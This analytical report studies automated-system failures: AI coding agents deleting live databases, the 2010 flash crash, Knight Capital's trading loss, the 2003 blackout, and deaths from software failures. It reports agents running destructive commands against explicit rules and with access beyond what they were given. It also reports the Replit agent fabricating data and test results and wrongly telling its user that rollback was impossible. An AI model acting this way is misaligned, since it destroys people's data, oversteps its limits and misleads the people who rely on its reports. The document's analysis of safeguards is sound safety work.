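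Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

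### The founder's account and the host's

After Crane wrote his post, Railway reported that it had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). By April 30 Crane agreed, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, even for customers who have never set up backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, but Railway had a newer one that neither he nor the agent could access.

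Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane also wanted limits on its actions there, so that a token for managing domains could not delete storage. Among the options Abdelwahab describes, only the login system for outside apps offers permissions that specific.

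In both accounts, the command took effect at once and the customer could not undo it. The same deletion made through Railway's website would have had a 48-hour grace period, which Railway has since extended to the command the agent used. Crane accepted one mistake of his own, keeping a production key on PocketOS's computer, in a reply to a critic that PC Gamer quoted.

### Replit, a shadow database and a Swedish television season

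In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also fabricated data and test results, which is hard to call an honest mistake.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. His posts, which LatestLY reproduced, report both the deletion and the recovery on July 18, so he seems to have discovered the loss within a day. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones automatically, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can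 plan but not act.

On July 28, 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal project. The developer had given it access to the database and asked it to repair the structure. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the structure, which requires a disposable "shadow" database. It mistakenly gave Prisma the live database's address instead of a shadow database's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer complained online that this had happened within ten minutes of first trying the agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. No safeguard stopped the command, and the damage was small mainly because the database served only a personal project.

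TV4, a Swedish broadcaster, attributed one reported deletion by an AI agent to human error. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into a server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before the premiere. TV4 at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown", as Örn (2026) reported in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. Its programme director then blamed human error and a backup that had not worked. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that her wording did not quite rule out AI involvement. A few days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI.

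The Swedish loss is therefore probably not an AI mistake, though it shows how a backup can fail when people need it. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, but the premiere has moved to 2027. It is unclear from the press reports how soon anyone noticed the deletion.

### The argument that mistakes limit themselves

The three AI cases seem to support the optimistic argument that people can notice and correct mistakes. An honest system has no reason to hide an error, and the harm is easy to see. A rental firm whose bookings have vanished will notice by the time the next customer arrives. People then restore the data and tighten the agent's permissions, which makes the same error less likely. A hacker who wanted to ruin PocketOS might instead have corrupted the backups for months before touching the live data.

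If this is right, r is high for most mistakes, and p falls after each one. Much of what happened after the deletions is consistent with this. All three owners recovered all or most of their data, and Replit and Railway changed their products within days.

Honesty protects against mistakes less than it seems to, because a system that makes a mistake has nothing to report until something reveals the harm. The PocketOS agent explained itself when Crane asked. An honest agent can also be wrong about the damage, as the Replit agent may have been when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could still restore.

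The lessons also spread slowly. Replit began separating test and live databases in July 2025, but this protected only its own customers. Nine months later, an agent doing staging work at PocketOS could still reach production data through a different company's system. Three months after that, another developer gave an agent access to a live database. Abdelwahab observes that many people now build software through agents, and that their experience varies much more than that of the engineers Railway designed its platform for. Some of them will make these errors for the first time, even if the earlier ones are well known in the industry.

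### When the action is faster than the review

The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, and no one watching the screen could reasonably have read the command, understood it and stopped it in that time. Crane found the deletion within ten minutes, but an agent working at that speed could delete more than 60 volumes in ten minutes.

A confirmation step would slow the agent down only if the agent can't complete it. If the system asks the user to type the word "delete", an agent can type it. Crane therefore called for approval through a separate channel, such as a text message to a person. But waiting for a person would break the automated scripts many companies use, which rely on Railway carrying out valid commands immediately. People who receive many approval requests may also start approving them without reading them.

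Confirmation would have been less useful in the Claude Opus 5 case. The agent had asked Prisma to compare two database structures, which sounds harmless, and a reviewer would have caught the mistake only by recognising that one address was the live database's. A rule requiring approval for commands containing the word "delete" would not have applied.

A grace period protects data even if nobody is paying attention when the agent acts, as long as someone discovers the error before the period ends. Railway's new 48-hour grace period would have made the PocketOS deletion a minor interruption, because people discovered the error within ten minutes. It would not help with an error that takes three months to find.

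### When the agent can reach the backups

PocketOS could not restore the data from its own backups because the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups. The chance of reversing a deletion from these backups, r, was therefore zero in this case. The same backups might have worked if the disk had only corrupted a few files, and a test of that kind would have made r look high.

PocketOS recovered its data from a copy that the agent's token could not reach. Such copies cover only some errors. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked the company for the same kind of recovery. Railway replied that this was a very different situation, because in the PocketOS case its safeguards had responded to the deletion of a whole volume. From outside the database, an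 instruction to remove every table can look like ordinary use.

Permissions can stop an agent before a backup is needed, but only if they cover every route to the data. Railway offers a connection designed for AI tools, with short-lived credentials and a fixed list of actions, and Abdelwahab writes that an agent using it can't "go rogue". The PocketOS agent instead found a powerful old token and sent its command to an older interface. Protecting the data therefore also requires closing unsafe routes, which includes finding forgotten tokens in unrelated files.

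Crane drew a similar conclusion about written instructions. Cursor's rules prohibited destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway. He argued that the limits have to be built into the token and the system that receives the command, so that they hold whatever the agent decides. This seems right, and it applies equally to careless employees.

### Errors that a backup cannot undo

Deletion is easier to notice than most errors. If the PocketOS agent had instead moved one reservation in 200 to the wrong day, every screen would have looked normal. A few customers would have complained, and each firm would probably have blamed its own staff. The nightly backups would also have saved the wrong dates.

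The longer such an error lasts, the harder it is to reverse. Restoring a backup from before the error also removes every correct booking made since, so someone has to work out which records are wrong, and other people may already have acted on them. In the Replit case, which also involved fake data, Lemkin noticed that his database was gone. Plausible fake entries in a working database give its owner much less reason to look.

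Restoring data also doesn't undo what happened while it was missing or wrong. PocketOS recovered its records, but the rental firms had already gone through Saturday without them. This matters far more when the stakes are higher. If an agent enters the wrong dose of a drug, the hospital can correct the record in seconds, but that doesn't help a patient who has already received the drug. Most ways a mistake could kill a million people would have to involve physical effects like these, which restoring data can't reverse.

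### What the cases can show about d and r

In all three AI cases, the agent's action took effect before anyone stopped it, but this doesn't show that d is zero. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 wrong deletions in a year and safeguards stop 990 of them. If only the other ten make the news, someone relying on news reports would estimate d at 0, when it is actually 0.99.

We can't learn much about r from the recoveries either. Even in a random sample, three recoveries out of three, counting the partial one in the Claude Opus 5 case, would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. The three AI cases are also far from a random sample. Crane wanted to warn other companies and put pressure on Railway, and Leib reported that his post drew more than 6.8 million views. A company that restored its data in an hour would have had little reason to publish anything,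 and one that lost everything might have preferred to keep it secret.

Public records can also be wrong about what happened. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. In the Swedish case, the first headlines blamed an AI agent that was probably not involved. A company may also report an agent's mistake as a technical fault because it finds that less embarrassing than admitting it gave the agent too much access.

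Calculating a rate would also require counting the commands that caused no incident. Hosting companies are better placed to do this. With its new grace period, for example, Railway could count the deletions that agents order and the ones that customers undo within 48 hours.

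## Automated trading failures in 2010 and 2012

One trading firm's error can spread through a financial market because it changes the prices that every other firm's software reacts to. By contrast, when an agent deletes a database, the harm mostly stays with one company and its customers. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital lost the company about $460 million in 45 minutes. The programs in both cases followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they too acted faster than people could step in.

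### The flash crash

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their joint findings are dated September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton recalled that bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The regulators did not name the firm. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press had widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell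 & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The firm used a program that set its sales target each minute at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's target for the next minute rose from 900 to 9,000. This rule works as long as high volume means that many people want to buy.

On May 6, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs usually hold a position only briefly, bought many of the first contracts the selling program sold. They soon tried to get rid of them, largely by selling to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. All this trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up although few new buyers had arrived. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas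 the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in E-mini futures. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. In a thin market, one batch of these orders can push the price down far enough to set off the next. CME Group's exchange had a safeguard for this situation, called stop logic. When the next trades could have started such a chain, the exchange paused trading but still let people enter, change and cancel orders. According to IFM (2011), a financial education body, the pause began at 2:45:28, exactly when the E-mini reached its low for the day. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose.

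The stock market had no equivalent device, and CME Group pointed out that shares kept falling after futures had stopped. A different safeguard may have made things worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling stocks, including Procter & Gamble and the consulting firm Accenture, to give buyers time to appear. Orders went instead to exchanges that had not slowed down, which often had fewer buyers. Accenture shares briefly traded for one cent, according to CME Group's account of the incident. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

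### The dispute over what caused it

CME Group denied that one seller had caused the crash. Its chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that trading that day totalled 5.7 million E-mini contracts, including about 1.6 million in the hour of the crash. The seller's 75,000 contracts were therefore less than 5% of that hour's trading. This small share is weaker evidence for CME's position than it seems, because much of the other trading consisted of firms buying and reselling within seconds, whereas the large seller only sold.

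*The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on May 6 much as they had on the previous three days, trading heavily but holding few contracts. That day, however, there was a large but short-lived excess of long-term sellers over long-term buyers. Other traders were willing to hold the surplus only at a far lower price. Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit.

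Misuse may also have contributed to the flash crash. On April 21, 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, against the trader Navinder Sarao, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Sarao later admitted spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to move the price. His orders may have added to the pressure on May 6, but he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The flash crash is therefore better evidence of how a badly chosen rule can interact with other firms' programs in a volatile market than of what a mistake can do by itself.

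### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The 2012 failure began inside one firm, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once a large one was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the software. This broke Power Peg, but they did not test the unused function after the change.

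In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, which had once switched on old code called Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg first. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and no second person checked the work.

When the programme started on August 1, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

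Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the failure. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. No control connected the limit to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so all eight now had the fault.

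Knight's staff misunderstood which change was faulty, so they spread the error by undoing a recent change, which is usually a sensible response to a software failure. An AI agent could make the same mistake by restoring an earlier version of a system without knowing what else depends on the new one.

### Were these normal accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for people to intervene. A nuclear plant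 has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a confused timetable does little damage.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds new interactions. An organisation can't easily give people the freedom to improvise when a complex system surprises them while also providing the quick, centrally planned responses that a tightly coupled system requires.

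The flash crash fits this theory well because most of the programs worked as designed and the harm came from their interaction. A safety device also had an unplanned effect when the New York exchange's slowdown sent orders to emptier markets.

Knight fits Perrow's theory less well. The reused flag and the failed repair were hidden interactions, but the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. This supports Perrow's main critics, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, which were complex and hazardous but had remarkably few serious accidents. People in these "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, checked each other's work and investigated small errors. On a carrier, even junior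 sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger.

Knight did few of these things. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Both theories have weaknesses. Perrow gave no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that this makes the theory hard to test. One can call almost any system complex after it has failed. The theory is also little help in predicting how often accidents will happen or how much harm they will do. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which may have been partly due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that the US nuclear forces had many close calls despite an apparently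 excellent record.

Applied to AI, Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will become more likely as more agents act on each other's outputs without delay, even if each agent is reliable. It also implies that using one AI to monitor another may add a new way for the system to fail. The best remedy would be to loosen the coupling between agents, for example with waiting periods and limits on what one agent can change. The theory could be too pessimistic, since software is easier to test and isolate than a reactor.

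High-reliability research predicts that AI can be safe where operators treat every small failure as a warning. But its methods depend on experienced people who know how the equipment normally behaves and have time to notice when something is wrong. AI developers replace their models every few months, and agents can finish a harmful action in seconds. The organisations it covered also controlled their own operations, whereas nobody controlled the whole market in 2010.

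### The nuclear industry as a model

In the opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 24, 2026), Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should learn from how the nuclear industry came to regulate itself. He describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another because if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may feel free, or forced, to do the same, and a serious accident could discredit them all. The possible accidents he lists include the shutdown of a power grid or water system and mass misdiagnosis in a health service.

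US nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, since an accident at one plant threatened the future of all the others. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its teams, which include experts from other companies, inspect and rate plants, and companies share what they learn from accidents and near misses. A poor rating embarrasses a plant's managers in front of their peers and can raise the plant's insurance costs.

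A similar body for AI could probably have caught something like Knight's missing checks. It would be less useful against another flash crash, because inspecting each firm separately does not reveal how the firms' programs will interact. The nuclear model also works less well for companies that have not yet had to rely on it. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that newcomers to the industry are especially likely to see INPO as red tape, and according to Futurism, several start-ups have avoided requests to join. AI has many newcomers and has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island to unite them.

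The nuclear industry may need to revise its methods as it adopts AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could introduce unexpected failures into reactor systems and erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers. High-reliability organisations depend heavily on those skills.

### Why the losses stayed contained

Trading errors are unusually easy to contain because they first affect records, which can be corrected. In 2010, investors who thought the low prices were wrong bought shares, and prices rose again. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from their pre-crash levels. Without the cancellations, some investors would have lost nearly everything they had in a stock because their orders arrived during the crash.

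Cancellation helped Knight much less, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. Knight had to dispose of most of its unwanted positions at a loss. Other traders had gained much of what Knight lost, and the loss was small compared with the market. Within days, a group of financial firms invested $400 million in Knight in return for a large stake. Knight merged with one of them, GETCO, in July 2013, and later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a 2010 rule on market access.

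After the flash crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require short automatic pauses in all markets. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in an individual stock after a large price move. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* documentation describes a safeguard CME added later, which can pause trading in a contract if its price moves more than a set amount within a set time, even if the price is far from any daily limit.

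FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reported early critics' concern that circuit breakers might make panic worse, with investors rushing to sell as soon as trading resumed. China's experience in January 2016 supports the critics. Its new market-wide breaker halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, investors hurried to sell before the market reached the second limit, and it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of use.

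On August 24, 2015, the prices of many US exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares. There were more than 1,200 trading halts that day, and some made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. A five-second pause helped in 2010 because there were willing buyers who only needed a moment to respond. A pause can't produce buyers when there are none, or give a firm the cash it needs to repay its lenders that afternoon.

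### Would AI make a run faster?

Bank runs were already fast before AI agents were common. In March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has argued that AI will speed up crises further. His lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover both crises and "monoculture", the reliance of many firms on similar systems. In a crisis, a financial firm can either stay, by holding its investments and continuing to lend, or run, by selling and demanding its money back. Staying is profitable if most other firms stay, but if most of them run, the last to leave may go bankrupt. AI systems can detect signs of a run and act on them almost immediately, so a run that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Faster selling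 also moves prices further before anyone can respond, so a smaller shock could start a crisis.

This argument describes what this report calls a structural risk, because it holds even if no AI makes a mistake. Each system might correctly judge that its firm should join a bank run, and together they would still bring down solvent banks. A mistake could provide the first shock, for example if several systems misread the same false report. Similar models are more likely to make such an error together. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage illustrates this problem outside finance.

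In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also warned that trading systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, which would be closer to misalignment.

Experimental results are more reassuring, though limited. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a classic test of herding. Participants decide in turn whether to buy or sell an asset. Each has a private clue about its value and can see the earlier trades. The models relied more on their own clues than people had in the original studies, so they followed the crowd less. But when the researchers steered them towards maximising profit, the models followed the crowd in situations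 where this was the best strategy. The result weakens the claim that AI is naturally prone to panic, but not Danielsson's argument, in which running is the best choice for each firm. The experiment also did not reproduce a bank run, in which firms owe one another money and must pay within hours.

International regulators have concentrated on supervision. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that shared models and data could produce herding and worsen a shortage of cash. It noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error at any of them, and that people can't realistically watch every decision in real time as use grows. The FSB suggested that firms may need other AI systems to do some of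 the monitoring.

The FSB found that banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for back-office work, so the danger is greater in the next few years than it is now. But adoption is moving quickly. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using AI agents.

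*FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the FSB issued its final guidance in October, with 12 recommended practices. Firms should decide in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). This is sensible protection against another failure like Knight Capital's. In a run, however, a firm whose agent waits for approval may sell after everyone else, so competition gives firms a reason to relax the rule. Market-wide limits such as circuit breakers avoid this problem.

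### From a financial crisis to mass deaths

A trading error could cause a million deaths only if the damage spread well beyond the stock market. Losses would first have to bankrupt banks or make lenders doubt that the banks could repay them. Credit would then become scarce, and firms would cut jobs. Governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed help, and poor countries might struggle to pay for imported food and medicine. People would die of poverty and untreated illness, or political upheaval would lead to war.

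Evidence on whether economic crises cause deaths through poverty and illness is mixed. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady, economists at the World Bank, estimated that the global financial crisis led to 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. Even the higher figure is a twentieth of a million, though it covers only infants in one region in one year. In rich countries, deaths often fall during recessions, possibly because of less traffic, less pollution and fewer accidents at work. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux (2009) found that US life expectancy rose during the worst years of the Great Depression, although suicides increased. A deep global depression could still kill a million people, most of them probably in poor countries, but this would depend heavily on how governments and aid agencies responded.

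Of the ways a financial crash could lead to catastrophe, war has the worst precedent. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022) that support for the Nazi party rose more in towns whose firms had depended on Danatbank, a large German bank that failed in 1931. The bank's collapse may therefore have helped Hitler to power, and tens of millions of people died in the war he started. But Germany had also recently lost a war, its democracy was weak, and politicians chose to appoint him. Other severe crises, including the one in 2008, did not lead to a world war.

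An AI trading mistake could therefore lead to a catastrophe, but the link is weak. AI could shorten the first stage from weeks to minutes, so a central bank might have to act before its officials could meet. The later stages would still take months or years, which gives people time to lend to banks, support the unemployed and send food. A failure of the payment system could do harm sooner, because shops and suppliers might be unable to trade even with full warehouses. The failure would need to last for weeks over a large area to threaten a million lives, and no trading failure so far has come close to that.

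## The 2003 North American blackout and the toll of software failures

A power failure can stop water pumps, lifts, traffic lights and medical equipment, so it affects people more directly than a fall in share prices does. On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, partly because of faulty alarm software in an Ohio control room. The blackout and other software disasters give a rough idea of how many people such failures have killed so far, and some writers expect AI errors to stay on the same scale.

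### Alarms that failed silently

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility that served the Cleveland and Akron area. FirstEnergy's operators could not watch every reading from the grid at once, so they relied on a program that sounded an alarm when something important changed. The program stalled after its last valid alarm at 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy had no other alarm to warn that the program had failed, and the operators took the silence to mean that the grid was fine.

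The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act at almost the same moment, in this case within milliseconds of each other. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), both processes changed the same data, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the error and could reproduce it only by slowing the program down. Customers of the manufacturer, GE Energy, had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the error.

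FirstEnergy had a backup server, but it failed for the same reason as the main one. Unprocessed data piled up until the main server stopped at 2:41. The backup took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and stopped 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main one and saw at 3:08 that all its programs were running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

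Between 3:05 and 3:42, FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The Task Force found that the main problem was trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, though many accounts blame lines that sagged in the heat. Lines do sag as they get hotter, but the first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched a tree.

Other people noticed the trouble and called. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, asked about a line that had briefly switched off. FirstEnergy's operators saw no sign of it on their own system and did not investigate. Later a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. An operator did not tell the computer staff that the system seemed to have a serious fault until 3:42. This is an example of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, although here the operators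 were misled by the absence of alarms.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been an independent check. It missed the loss of the first line because it did not monitor that line as a key one. Its screens showed only that circuit breakers had changed position, not that a line had failed. MISO's model of the grid could have warned of the next overload, but it had stopped giving usable results because nobody had entered a line failure elsewhere in Ohio. In the formula, d for the whole arrangement was far lower than the number of safeguards suggests.

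### Seven minutes

At 4:05:57 p.m., protective relays disconnected a fourth major line, which was heavily overloaded. These relays switch off a line when they detect low voltage and high current, which usually mean a short circuit. Overloaded lines now showed the same pattern, so relays disconnected lines that had no fault, and the power shifted to other lines. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

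The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade like this once it has started. The grid was tightly coupled, like the markets in the flash crash. But FirstEnergy could have prevented this one before 4:05 by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much. The operators had the authority to disconnect customers but did not know they needed to.

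GE Energy (2004) objected to news reports that blamed its software for the blackout, and pointed out that operators still had access to accurate information. Much of FirstEnergy's system did go on collecting good data and sending it to neighbouring organisations. The Task Force also found that FirstEnergy had planned badly, trained its operators too little for emergencies and neglected its trees. The software error would probably have done little harm on a day when no lines failed. But access to the data was not enough, because without alarms the operators had no particular reason to search through hundreds of readings.

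### How many people died?

Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The relays that spread the blackout also kept it fairly short. They disconnected lines and generators before surges could destroy them, so utilities mostly had to restart equipment rather than replace it. An error that wrecked many large transformers would be much harder to recover from, since replacements can take more than a year to arrive.

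The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths in New York City than expected for the time of year, an increase of 28%. The researchers suggested several reasons, including stairs that frail people had to climb, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. If the rest of the blackout area had extra deaths at New York's rate, the total would have been around 560. This is only a rough guess, because the length of the outage and the share of people living in tall buildings varied a lot.

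Evidence from a more recent blackout suggests a similar death toll. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days. The 95% confidence interval runs from −35 to 330, so the total may be due to chance, though the increase among people aged 65 to 84 was clearer. A later multi-country study, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated about 160 indirect deaths, in addition to seven that Spain had officially confirmed.

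Large blackouts that last hours or days therefore seem to kill tens or hundreds of people. We can't multiply these figures to predict the toll of a month-long blackout. Hospitals have generators and households have some food, but the death rate would probably rise sharply as fuel, clean water and medicines ran out.

### The record of software disasters

The table lists well-documented failures in which software or automation contributed to deaths. None of these failures depended on a program having its own aims.

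| Failure | Deaths | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation machines, 1985–1987 | Several, from six massive overdoses | Software errors, with no hardware safeguards to stop the beam |
| Patriot missile battery, Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | A timing error made the system look for an incoming missile in the wrong place |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 90 in New York City | A silent alarm failure, overgrown trees and poor emergency training |
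| Uber self-driving test car, 2018 | 1 | Engineers had switched off the emergency brake |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 in two crashes | Software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor reading |
| COVID-19 test data, England, 2020 | 1,521 to 2,049 (estimate) | An old spreadsheet format dropped cases, which delayed contact tracing |

The highest estimated toll comes from Fetzer and Graeber (2020), *Does Contact Tracing Work?*. English health officials used an Excel file format that dropped any cases beyond its limit of 65,536 rows, so 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests from late September and early October 2020 reached contact tracers late. The infected people got their results, but nobody promptly told an estimated 48,000 of their contacts to isolate. By chance, the error delayed many more cases in some districts than in others, and Fetzer and Graeber compared how the epidemic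 developed in each.

They advise against taking the size of the effect at face value, because infections spread between districts and small differences can grow quickly. Their lower estimate of 126,836 extra infections also seems high, because it amounts to eight for every delayed case within a few weeks, while an official assessment that September had judged that contact tracing was having only a marginal effect on transmission. The true toll may be well below 1,500. Among the other cases, the two 737 MAX crashes had the largest toll, killing 346 people.

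The 737 MAX software worked as Boeing had designed it. It lowered the plane's nose when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to a stall, but it relied on only one of the plane's two such sensors. When that sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Two planes crashed, the second less than five months after the first, while Boeing was still working on a fix.

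The Patriot failure came from a simpler error that grew with time. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a slightly rounded value of 0.1, which lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours the clock was off by about 0.34 seconds, in which an incoming Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, notes that nobody had expected the system to run continuously for so long. Corrected software had reached Saudi Arabia the day before the attack, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), but the battery did not install it in time. The system failed to protect the 28 soldiers who died, but an Iraqi missile killed them, and a working Patriot might also have missed it.

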